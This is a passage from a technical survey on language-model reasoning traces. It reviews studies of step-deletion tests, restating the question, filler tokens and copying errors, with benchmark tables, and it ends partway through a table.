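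Reasoning mode clearly helped Qwen3-8B. With only the first two totals visible, the model was right 68.7% of the time with reasoning on and never with it off. Wang and colleagues attribute this to computation inside the model. But in reasoning mode Qwen3 writes a trace before it answers, so it could have worked out the missing totals there, restoring the steps that had been cut.

### Deleting one step

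A single-deletion test removes one step and keeps everything before and after it. Wang and colleagues record whether this breaks a correct answer:

break(t) = 1 if the answer is right with the full trace and wrong without step t, and 0 otherwise

They average this over many problems and add up the averages for all the steps:

effective logical depth = c × Σ average of break(t)

The constant c only sets the scale. If c is 1, the effective logical depth is the expected number of steps that would each turn a right answer wrong if deleted alone. The measure is named after Bennett's logical depth but doesn't calculate it. Its value depends on the model, the prompt and what the model is allowed to write after the deletion.

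The rolls trace shows the main weakness of this test. Suppose a model reads the trace with one step missing and has to answer at once:

| Deleted step | Where the model can still find the answer | Break |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeats the question | Steps 3, 4 and 5 | 0 |
| 2. One eighth is left | Steps 3, 4 and 5 | 0 |
| 3. 48 / 8 = 6 | Steps 4 and 5 | 0 |
| 4. Six rolls remain | Steps 3 and 5 | 0 |
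| 5. Check by subtraction | Steps 3 and 4 | 0 |

Every step looks unnecessary, and the effective logical depth is 0. Steps 3 and 4 each look unnecessary because the other contains the same result, and the check repeats it a third time. Yet a model that can't solve the problem without writing out the calculation might fail if all three were missing. Adding a restatement to a trace can therefore make the original calculation look less necessary without changing how the model found the answer.

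Zhai and colleagues also deleted single steps, and only 205 of 11,549 deletions (1.8%) turned a correct answer wrong. This shows only that most steps can be removed one at a time, though Zhai and colleagues take it as further evidence that most steps are dispensable.

Their own results show the difference. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B needed the first 39% of a trace, on average, before it could answer correctly. Yet only 7 of 1,416 single deletions (0.5%) changed its answer. A trace with one step missing usually still contains its conclusion, which is often sufficient for answering correctly. When Zhai and colleagues showed a reader only the last part of QwQ-32B's traces, the reader gave the right answer every time, even when that part was just 5% of the trace.

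Deleting all the copies of a result together would avoid this problem, but the researcher would first have to find them, and neither string matching nor similarity scores can do that reliably.

### Reading off an answer and solving again

Wang and colleagues separately tested two ways a model can use a solution with missing steps. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct human-written solutions to 1,000 GSM8K problems, with the first one, two or three steps removed. In the Extract version, the model saw only the remaining steps and had to get the answer from them. In the Repair version, it also saw the question and could solve the problem again. They kept only the problems that the model got right with the full solution, so accuracy starts at 100% in both versions.

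| Steps removed from the start | Extract | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 76.5% |

The first steps were almost irrelevant for reading off the answer in the Extract version, but the model did worse without them in the Repair version, even though that version contains everything in Extract plus the question. The end of the solution usually states the answer, so the right number was probably still visible in most of these failures. The question seems to have led the model to solve the problem again from an incomplete solution instead of copying the result.

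Reading off an answer works after some deletions but not others. When Wang and colleagues deleted a single step, Extract failed in 26% of cases for the second step, 38% for the third and 46% for the fourth. These figures exclude cases in which the correct number no longer appeared anywhere. The deleted step was probably often the last one, which left a different number at the end for the model to copy. Repair's failure rate varied less, from 19 to 22% across the first four steps.

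Deleting steps also changes how a solution looks, which may account for much of the effect. In a separate comparison by Wang and colleagues, accuracy in the Repair version was 88.3% with the full solution, 70.2% with the first two steps deleted, and 83.0% with those steps masked but the format kept. Deletion and masking remove the same content, but keeping the format reduced the loss from 18.1 to 5.3 percentage points, or by about 70%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the missing calculations matter more than the format.

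### Searching for the smallest sufficient set

A researcher can look for the smallest set of steps from which the model still gives the same answer, instead of judging steps one at a time. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, call this set the minimal core. Testing every possible set takes 2ᵀ trials for T steps, which is 1,024 for a 10-step trace and over a million for a 20-step one.

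They therefore use a greedy search:

1. Start with the full trace.
2. Try deleting each remaining step in turn.
3. Among the deletions that leave the answer unchanged, make the one that does the least harm, for example to the model's confidence in that answer.
4. Repeat until every further deletion would change the answer.

A 10-step trace needs at most 55 trials. The search also solves part of the duplicate problem, because once it has deleted step 3 of the rolls trace, it tests step 4 without that copy. But the result may not be the smallest possible set of steps, because the search never tries removing two steps together when removing either alone would change the answer.

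Chowdhury and Manocha applied the search to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 32B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5, on six sets of mathematics, science and common-sense questions. The traces averaged 9.9 steps and the cores averaged 5.3. Overall, 46% of the steps were removable, and the model kept its original answer in 86% of cases. The removable share ranged from 34% for the 7B model on AIME 2024 to 61% for GPT-5 on GSM8K.

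The 86% is puzzling because the search is supposed to make only deletions that leave the answer unchanged. If it did, and the model answered consistently, the figure would be 100%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The model may have given different answers to the same text, in which case some deletions may have passed the test by luck.

When Chowdhury and Manocha removed 40% of the steps at random, the model kept its answer in 57% of cases, compared with 84% when a greedy search chose which steps to remove. At 50%, the figures were 47% and 79%. Other models gave the same answer from the steps the search kept in 85% of cases, compared with 64% for random selections of the same length. The search therefore finds steps that matter more than average to a model reading them.

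Those steps may not be the ones that solved the problem. In the rolls trace, step 4 is sufficient on its own because it states the answer, and so is step 5. A search that found the smallest sufficient set could discard the abstraction and the division and keep only the restatement or the check. If the model could answer from the question alone, the smallest set would be empty.

The same issue arises in a published example, which gives a + b = 10 and ab = 21 and asks for a² + b². The search keeps three of the trace's six steps. But step 4 already states that the result is 58, so a model that copied the number would need only that step. GPT-5's cores on GSM8K had 3.8 steps on average, although such a strong model might well solve these school problems with no trace. Without a result for an empty trace, it is hard to tell what the kept steps contributed.

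The size of a core also depends on choices that have little to do with reasoning. The removable share was 33% when the reasoning was split into paragraphs, 46% when it was split into numbered steps, and 51% when it was split into sentences. The share fell from 46% to 32% when the prompt asked for concise reasoning. It fell to between 34% and 39% under a stricter rule that required the probabilities of all candidate answers to stay nearly the same.

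Finally, the test preserves the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. If a trace concludes that 18 rolls remain, its minimal core contains the steps that lead a reader to 18.

### Replacing a step and rewriting what follows

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, defined probabilities for whether a cause was necessary and whether it was sufficient. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt them to traces:

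- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that supplying the trace would turn a wrong answer into a right one.
- The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a step would turn a right answer into a wrong one.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS, is the chance that the answer is right with the original trace and wrong with the replacement.

If the original trace always leads to the right answer, the last quantity simplifies to

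PNS = 1 − P(right answer | step replaced and the rest rewritten)

To estimate a step's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), Yu and colleagues first check that the trace gives the correct answer. They then take each step in order, generate an alternative to it, and have a model write several new endings. A second model checks whether each new trace is sound. If two of ten pass, the step's PNS is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. They keep steps that score above a chosen threshold and drop the others.

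The model rewrites everything after the replaced step, so no later copy of that step remains to supply the same result. Replacing step 3 of the rolls trace, for example, also removes steps 4 and 5. But the model can repeat the division in the new ending, and then step 3 gets a low score even though the division was essential. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the new text to differ in meaning from the old, which is difficult to enforce when a problem has only one sensible calculation.

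The score also depends on what replaces the step. If a researcher replaces step 2 with "The baker sells 36 rolls in the morning", which begins another correct solution, nearly every new ending will reach 6 and step 2 will look unnecessary. If the replacement is "Three quarters remain after the morning", many endings will reach 18 and step 2 will look necessary. Even a restatement can look necessary, because changing step 4 to "So eight rolls remain" could make the final answer wrong, although deleting step 4 would do no harm.

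Yu and colleagues are unclear about what kind of step should replace the original. Their definition calls for an incorrect or corrupted step, but their procedure generates an alternative one. Replacing a step with an error tests whether the model can recover from a mistake, while replacing it with a correct alternative tests whether the problem has another solution.

In one version of the experiment, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the original traces and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the new endings:

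| Problems | Steps before | Steps after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.9 | 3.0 | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| MATH-500 | 50.3 | 11.0 | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| AIME | 108.7 | 76.7 | 43.3% | 56.7% |

The procedure removed 87% of the steps on GSM8K but only 29% on the much harder AIME problems. This fits what PNS measures, since a model has more ways to recover from losing a step when the problem is easy. The rise in accuracy is harder to interpret because the procedure receives the correct answer as an input and can select for traces that lead to it, which a model can't do on a new question.

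### How the chance of success changes along a trace

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, look at whether writing a step made the model more likely to succeed. They cut a trace at many points, let the model finish it 128 times from each, and count the correct answers:

chance of success after t tokens = correct endings / 128

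This test lets the model continue its working freely and shows whether it is on course to find the result, whereas truncation with a forced answer shows whether it can already state the result. Like information gain, this test reveals little on problems that are easy for the model, so Bachmann and colleagues left out problems that a model always solved.

On average, the model's chance of success rises steadily along traces that end correctly. Its chance before writing a token equals the average of its chances after each token it might write, weighted by their probabilities, so the average across all traces stays level. Traces that end correctly contain a disproportionate share of the tokens that raise this chance, and Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average for these traces never falls.

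Individual traces are much less orderly. On AIME 2024, the chance rose more or less steadily in only 15% to 45% of correct traces, depending on the model. Sharp rises over a short stretch occurred in 36% to 62% of them, and sharp falls in 5% to 41%. In one trace from Qwen2.5-7B, the chance fell when the model tried a standard inequality that didn't suit the problem. It recovered when the model noticed that two unknowns had to be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The last jump came from simple arithmetic that the model tended to get wrong.

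The removable share can't show such a fall because it records only the first point at which the model answers correctly. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the trace produced it. In up to 20% of correct traces, the chance of a correct answer stayed near zero until just before the answer. Bachmann and colleagues attribute most of these cases to guessing. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B produced a long, unsuccessful attempt, wrote that its answer didn't follow from it, and guessed 80, which was correct.

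Flat stretches are the most relevant to restatement and the easiest to misread as padding. Bachmann and colleagues point out that they can contain necessary work, such as a long multiplication that the model always gets right. The chance of a correct answer doesn't rise during the multiplication because the model was already going to get it right. If something stopped the model from writing it out, the answer might well be wrong.

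Zhai and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a step that the model no longer needs once the trace exists and a step that never helped. A calculation may lead the model to the right method, but can then be deleted because a later step contains the result. None of the deletion tests on finished traces can detect that the calculation helped, since the later step exists only because the model wrote the earlier one.

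The same difficulty affects the opening restatement. When a model starts with no reasoning written, most of its 128 attempts will probably begin by repeating the question. The chance of success measured before the restatement then already includes any benefit from writing it, so it will not change after the restatement, whether or not restating helps. To measure the benefit, a researcher has to stop the model from restating the question, let it otherwise reason freely, and compare its accuracy with that of normal traces.

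## Do repetition and extra words help a model reach the answer?

Repeating the question can help a language model even though the copy adds no new information. The model processes the second copy with the whole question already in context, and the extra tokens allow more computation before it answers.

### Why a copy could help

At each token, a language model builds up a list of numbers that a stack of layers updates one after another. Within each layer, an operation called attention brings in material from other positions in the text:

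output at token t = Σ a(t, s) × v(s), summed over all positions s ≤ t

Here v(s) is the information from position s, and the weights a(t, s) add up to 1. The condition s ≤ t means that a token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens.

Suppose a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. The model processes the names before it reaches the question, so nothing marks the 25th name as the one that matters. The tokens at the end can draw on the whole list, but only on what the model computed about each name without the question. If the prompt contains everything twice, the model can use the question when it processes the second copy of each name.

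Added tokens give a model more room for computation, whatever their content. A model with L layers makes L updates at each token, so n more tokens allow n × L more updates. But the longest chain of dependent updates is still L, because layer 10 at any token can use only results from layer 9 and below. Writing a result down lets the chain continue past L, because the written token becomes input to the first layer. In the addition task described earlier, each running total depends on the one before, so a row of dots can't replace the totals. Dots might still help a model look up two separate facts at the same time.

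A copied question is like a string of dots in that it feeds no new result back into the model. The copy should do better than dots of the same length if processing the question twice helps, but only equally well if the extra length is all that matters.

### Repeating the question in the prompt

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) compared ordinary prompts with the same prompts written twice. They tested seven models in February and March 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and told them not to reason. They used seven benchmarks and ran three of them twice, once with the answer options after the question and once with the options first, which made 70 comparisons. Repetition did significantly better in 47 of them and significantly worse in none. Their threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone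 would produce only about seven significant results, split between better and worse.

The details fit the explanation from attention. Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question, an order in which the model would otherwise process the options without having seen the question. The largest gain described was on the list of 50 names, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21.33% to 97.33%, but the researchers designed that task to show the effect, so it is weak evidence about ordinary questions. When they replaced the copy with periods of the same length and told the model to ignore them, accuracy did not improve, so the content of the copy mattered for these models.

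Earlier results were mixed. In 2023 Xiaohan Xu and colleagues introduced re-reading, a prompt that gives the question, tells the model to read it again and repeats it. They found that it improved reasoning. In 2024 Sagi Shaier repeated only the question part of the prompt and found no gain. The order of the text may explain the null result. If a passage comes before the question, the model can already use the whole passage when it first processes the question. Repeating only the question doesn't make the model process the passage again, as repeating the entire prompt would.

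The benefit of repeating the prompt nearly disappears when the model reasons in writing. When Leviathan and colleagues asked models to think step by step, repetition gave significantly better results in 5 of 28 comparisons, significantly worse results in 1, and no significant difference in 22. Chance alone would produce about three significant results, so this is weak evidence of any gain. They had expected this because a reasoning trace often begins by restating the prompt, so repeating the prompt beforehand only adds a third copy.

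In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on five benchmarks with Qwen2.5-32B, a text model from 2024. Repeating the question raised the average score by 3.1 points when the model had to answer directly and by 0.7 points when the prompt allowed reasoning.

This doesn't prove that the written restatement is what makes the copy in the prompt unnecessary, because other parts of the trace, such as intermediate results, could have the same effect. A better test would be to have the same model reason with and without an opening restatement, and see whether repeating the prompt helps only when the restatement is missing.

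Images allow an indirect version of that test, because a model can restate a question in words but can't copy an image into a written trace. The image usually comes first in the prompt, so the model processes it before seeing the question. Zhang and colleagues repeated the image and the question together. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a relative of the text model that also takes images, this raised the average over 12 benchmarks by 1.3 points for direct answers and 1.4 points with reasoning allowed. On the much newer Qwen3.8-27B, the gain was between 2.2 and 2.9 points at low, medium and very high reasoning effort. Repetition still helped with reasoning allowed when the model couldn't make the copy itself, which supports the explanation Leviathan and colleagues gave for text.

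The evidence that the question guides how a model processes the repeated image is weaker. Averaged over three model families, repeating the image after the question raised scores by 0.5 points, and repeating it before the question raised them by 0.4. In one family, repeating it before the question helped more. Repeating both the image and the question raised scores by 0.8 points.

A copy in the prompt also adds little time, because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once but has to generate a trace token by token. Leviathan and colleagues measured no increase in response time except for Claude models with very long prompts.

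### When the model restates the question itself

Hao and colleagues used training to compare models that open with a restatement and models that don't. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solve about 7,000 GSM8K training problems and edit the correct solutions into two versions, one that opened with a restatement and one that didn't. They then trained three models on each version. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K and on MathQA, a multiple-choice set that was not part of the training:

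| Model | GSM8K, trained without restatement | GSM8K, trained with it | MathQA, trained without restatement | MathQA, trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90.8 | 94.2 | 47.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3 | 93.1 | 51.8 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.5 | 78.2 | 31.4 | 34.8 |

The version with restatement did better in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, where the difference shrank to 0.2 points (79.5% against 79.7%) under a looser rule for reading the answer. Most of the gaps are two or three points, small enough for chance differences between training runs to matter.

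The two versions may also differ in more than the opening. When gpt-oss-120b added a restatement, it was instructed to repeat the question or key parts of it several times during the reasoning. It can't have repeated much, because the solutions averaged 175 tokens with restatement and 136 without.

#### A cue in the middle of a failed trace

In a different experiment, Hao and colleagues took GSM8K traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut each in half, and let the model continue, either directly or after the words "now I need to look back at the question again". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B then answered correctly 15.85% of the time without the cue and 26.22% with it. Qwen3-8B scored 21.34% without it and 29.27% with it. Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no training in reasoning, scored 10.56% either way.

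The comparison with a direct continuation is important because some traces fail by chance, and a second attempt at the later half will fix them. The cue did better than direct continuation, but the samples were probably small. The percentages for the two reasoning models are consistent with 164 traces each, which would mean the cue added 17 correct answers for one model and 13 for the other.

The inserted words did not include the question, but Hao and colleagues observed that the model tended to go back over the original quantities and conditions on its own. It's unclear whether this restating is why the model succeeded. When a trace is heading for a wrong answer, anything that makes the model drop its current line of reasoning might help, so "now I need to start again" might have worked as well.

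In a partial check on harder problems, from AIME 2024 and MATH-500, inserting a reminder followed by the full question did better than inserting a generic word such as "So" or "Hmm". But the reminder also tells the model to start over, which a generic word doesn't, so this comparison can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of repeating the question.

#### What attention shows about the opening

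Without any intervention, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 63.8% of GSM8K problems correctly when its trace opened with a restatement and 57.2% when it didn't. The two groups of problems may differ in difficulty, so Hao and colleagues don't treat the gap as an effect of restating. They looked for a mechanism in the attention weights instead.

In the model's middle layers (7 to 18 of 32), tokens in correct traces gave 14.45% of their attention to the opening of the trace, compared with 11.58% in wrong traces. The gap was smaller for attention to the question itself (12.17% and 11.51%). Hao and colleagues conclude that the restatement is an anchor, a nearby version of the problem that later steps use instead of the original.

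Trace length could produce much of that gap. The figures are averages over every token in a trace, and early tokens have little to draw on except the question and the opening. Short traces therefore average higher, and correct traces tend to be shorter. Comparing the first 32 tokens position by position avoids this problem. Correct traces still drew more on the opening, and the difference was significant at 10 of the 32 positions.

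The "opening" may also include more than the restatement. The classifier marked an average of 219 tokens as the opening, yet in the training data the restatement accounted for a difference of only 39 tokens. Different models wrote the two sets of traces, but such a large discrepancy suggests that the 219 tokens often include the first steps of the solution. If so, restatement makes up less of a GSM8K trace than the quarter estimated earlier, and correct traces relied on their early calculations as well as on the restated question. When Hao and colleagues counted only the first 32 tokens as the opening, the gap between correct and wrong traces was 2.19 percentage points, averaged over all layers, so part of the gap probably does come from the restatement.

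They also measured how much the opening raises the log-probability of the text that follows, and found an average rise of 1.14 nats per token in correct traces and 1.29 in wrong ones (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Some rise was inevitable because the model had generated that text with the opening in its context. The slightly larger rise in wrong traces means that an opening can also make a mistaken solution more probable.

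### Do the words matter, or only the room?

If a restatement helps by giving the model more tokens to compute over, its wording shouldn't matter. Researchers test this by replacing the words with meaningless filler. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that small models can learn to use dots in place of written reasoning. The models needed special training on solutions whose parts they could compute in parallel, as the limit on chains of updates would predict.

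Larger models have since become able to benefit from extra tokens without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems without written reasoning. He placed either extra copies of the problem or a count such as "1 2 3" before the answer. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 51.2% with five copies and to 51.0% with a count to 300. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as counting.

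On generated arithmetic problems, each with six to eight whole numbers, models differed much more (figures are percentages correct):

| Model | Problem once | Ten copies | Count to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
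| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 18.0 |

Repeating the question helps Opus 4.5 little more than adding counting tokens does, so nearly all of the benefit comes from having extra tokens. GPT-5.2 gains only from repetition. Gemini 3 Pro gains from repetition but does much worse with counting, and nobody has explained why. However, in a follow-up on questions that require three facts in a row, 300 counting tokens raised its accuracy from 18% to 34%. The follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, leaves the Gemini models out of one comparison because some amounts of filler and repetition made them reason in writing despite their instructions, so their scores are harder to interpret than the others.

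Most of the benefit of repeating a problem comes from the first two extra copies. On a larger set of arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5 scored 46.2% when given the problem once, 55.1% with two copies, 58.5% with three, 60.4% with ten and 59.9% with forty.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did not improve significantly in Greenblatt's tests, although both improved when Leviathan and colleagues repeated their prompts. The tasks may explain the difference. Greenblatt put the instructions before the problem, and an arithmetic expression doesn't end with a question that changes how the earlier parts should be read, so a second pass had less to correct. Fairly weak models seem able to benefit from repetition that makes up for the order of the text, but only stronger ones seem able to use extra tokens for calculation.

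#### What a model computes over filler

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the filler positions directly in two large open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the models had to add two factual values, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Kimi K2 improved from 27.3% to 35.6% with a count to 50 as filler. In another task, the models had to solve a set of linked equations. Filler roughly doubled the share of correct answers, from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2.

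Filler before the question gave no improvement, so a longer prompt is not enough by itself. The extra tokens are useful only after the model has processed the question.

The attention weights of DeepSeek-V3 show that filler relays information from the question to the answer. Without filler, the position that produces the answer directed as much as 15.8% of its attention to the question in one middle layer. With filler, that fell to 3–4%, and the answer position attended instead to the filler, which attended to the question. Brauer and colleagues also translated the model's internal numbers at each filler position into the word they most resembled. In the addition task, the first fact appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually still there but the sum was missing.

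To check that the answer depended on these positions, they transplanted the stored numbers for the filler between two questions that had the same number to add but a different fact. After the transplant, the answer to the question the stored numbers came from rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots are the same for every question, so the text of the filler can't explain the change.

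Filler also helps when the model writes it. Brauer and colleagues suppressed the reasoning of Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, and showed it examples with filler. It then produced its own filler in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with a count to 25. This result bears most closely on reasoning traces. If a model can calculate while it writes dots, it may also be calculating while it writes out the question, even though a reader would see only a copy of the question.

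Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and found that filler helped many but not all of them, and that the kind of filler that worked varied by model.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with blank images. They placed a plain white image, which adds length but no content, between two copies of the question and scored the models on seven reasoning benchmarks. MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 1.6 points higher than with the two copies alone, and 1.1 points higher than when the real image appeared a second time. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained only 0.1 points from the white image and did 1.9 points better with the real one.

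### Longer and shorter versions of the same reasoning

In most of these experiments, the model is not allowed to write out its reasoning. In an ordinary trace it can write down intermediate results, which is a better use of tokens than writing dots. That leaves the question of whether extra words around those results add anything.

Comparing long traces with short ones does not show whether extra words help, because models write more when a problem is hard for them. For Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode, longer traces were more often wrong, with a correlation of −0.25. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, removed most of this effect by pairing traces. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times, then looked for two traces from the same model that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A language model judged whether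 the plans matched without seeing the numbers.

On MATH-500, the longer trace made almost no difference for 13 reasoning models from various developers, being right 0.5 percentage points less often than the shorter one. For five small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, it was right 1.9 points more often. Models without reasoning training gained 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Some of them gained more on GSM8K, such as Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points.

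Wang and Reid then had a language model label what the longer trace in each pair added, without telling it which answers were right. Elaboration and restatement were no more common in pairs where the longer trace won than in pairs where it lost. Checking was more common when the longer trace won, both for the DeepSeek models and for the other reasoning models. Both results held with a second labeller.

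This is the most direct evidence that restatement in a finished trace usually adds nothing, but both traces in a pair follow the same plan. If an opening restatement helps the model take account of a condition and choose a better plan, the comparison can't measure that benefit. Both traces may also have opened with a restatement. The result therefore applies only to additional restatement after the model has chosen a plan.

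#### Filler inside a solution

For a more controlled test, Wang and Reid took reference solutions to GSM8K problems and had Qwen3-32B write them out at different lengths. Each model saw the question and a solution without its final step, and had to give the answer at once. One version of the solution had about 19 words and another about 139. A third was the short version padded to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The differences in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

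| Model | Padded version compared with short version | 139-word solution compared with padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Padding did little for any model except Mistral-7B, and even for that model most of the gain required real content. These models are smaller or older than the ones that benefited from filler in the experiments above, so a stronger model might make more use of padding.

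The longer solutions do contain restatement. One of Wang and Reid's example problems is about a boy who has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles the rest. Where a short solution has the line "14 − 5 = 9", a long one has a sentence saying that he gives away five of his fourteen toys and has nine left. That sentence repeats a fact from the question, but it puts the fact next to the calculation that uses it and shows what the 14 and the 9 stand for.

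This seems to conflict with the paired traces, where extra words did not help most reasoning models. The reason may be that the models in this test had to continue another model's solution and could use the explanation to work out what each number meant. A model that has just done the calculation itself already has that information in its earlier text and internal state.

Extra wording can also do harm. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, the longest solutions lowered accuracy by 4.4 points for Phi-3-mini and 3.6 points for Yi-1.5-9B compared with the shortest. The ICML 2026 version of *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* suggests a reason, based on an experiment with quiz questions that reveal their clues one at a time. Naming a person or thing in the reasoning trace raised the probability of that name as the answer by 12 to 17 nats, a factor of at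 least 160,000, without lowering the probability of rival answers by a similar amount. Whether elaboration helped or hurt depended on whether it brought up the right name or a wrong one. Restating the question usually introduces no new candidates, so it should be safer than free elaboration, unless the model miscopies the question.

### When a restatement does work and when it is idle

A restatement can help most before the model has worked anything out, when the question gives its details first and its request last. It can also help later, if the trace has gone wrong and the model needs to return to a condition it missed. In both cases the model still has to make a decision that depends on the question. One copy seems to be enough for most purposes, because repeating the prompt adds little once the model reasons in writing.

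The amount of copying matters as well. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on mathematics problems in prompts of about 64,000 tokens. It measured overlap as the share of ten-token sequences that a trace had in common with the prompt. When overlap was below 0.4, the model got 55 to 64% of the problems right. At higher overlap, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the traces grew to more than 58,000 tokens. The failures may have caused the copying, since a model that can't find the relevant facts may keep reproducing the prompt in search of them. Still, accuracy stayed low despite all the copying. A useful restatement of a long prompt has to pick out the few facts that matter, so it is partly an abstraction.

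In the rolls trace, step 1 could help because it restates the 48 and the two fractions after the model has read what it has to find. Because there are only about 25 words to reread, a strong model would probably gain little, but a weaker one might avoid taking half of the wrong quantity. Step 4 repeats a result the model has just written, when no calculation is left for repetition or extra tokens to improve.

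## How do repetitive steps cause errors?

A step that repeats earlier content gives a model another chance to get it wrong, and it lengthens the text that every later token depends on. It can also make a mistake look better supported than it is, use up tokens that the model needs for its answer, or start a loop. Researchers have seen cut-off answers and loops directly in reasoning traces. Most evidence for the other effects comes from related tasks, such as copying lists or answering questions in padded prompts.

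### Miscopied facts

Suppose a model miscopies a quantity 0.5% of the time, and each error is independent of the others. The rolls question contains three quantities, so a trace that wrote them all out eight times would contain 24 copies. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.995²⁴ ≈ 11%

But repetition can also correct errors. If a model made three independent copies of one number and went with the majority, it would be wrong only if at least two copies were wrong:

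3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³ ≈ 0.0075%

This is about 67 times better than a single copy. The gain requires the model to make each copy from the original and then compare the copies. In a trace, the model may instead make the second copy from the first and the third from the second, so an early error carries over. The majority is then wrong whenever the second copy is, which happens 1 − 0.995² ≈ 1% of the time, twice the error rate of a single copy. If the model makes both later copies from the first, the majority is no more accurate than a single copy.

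*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) predicts that models should recover from copying errors more easily than from calculation errors, because they can still go back to the correct number in the question. An error that appears several times should be harder to recover from, since the text contains more apparent evidence for it.

#### How often models miscopy

Copying errors were once very common. *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (2021) examined a model trained to find remainders by long division. The model got 91 of 500 problems wrong, and in 69 of them the first error was a copying error. In 44 of those 69, the model worked out the correct remainder but miscopied it into the sentence that stated the answer. That sentence restates a conclusion, as step 4 of the rolls trace does, so even a restatement can introduce an error.

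By 2024, models rarely miscopied numbers in school mathematics. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) checked for this error in nine models' answers to problems with altered numbers. It found 7 cases in 900 answers at the hardest of six levels, 4 of them from Qwen 2.5 7B. If each of that model's 100 answers copied eight numbers, its error rate would match the assumed 0.5% per copy. GPT-4o and four other models made no such errors in 300 answers each.

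The best models of 2025 did much better still. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a list and add them. GPT-5 could process 2,176 numbers in one response and get the total right at least 80% of the time. If errors were independent and the model never corrected them, this would mean an error rate of about 0.01% per number. At that rate, the risk of an error over 24 copies would be 0.25% instead of 11%.

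#### Are copying errors independent?

An experiment on copying makes it possible to check the assumption of independence. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open models to copy lists of decimals, each about 28 digits long, into computer code. Each model copied a list of 100 numbers about 200 times. With independent errors, the share of perfect lists should equal the share of numbers copied correctly, raised to the power of 100:

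| Model | Numbers copied correctly | Perfect lists expected | Perfect lists observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.85% | 86% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.67% | 72% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.69% | 73% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.38% | 7% | 94.5% |

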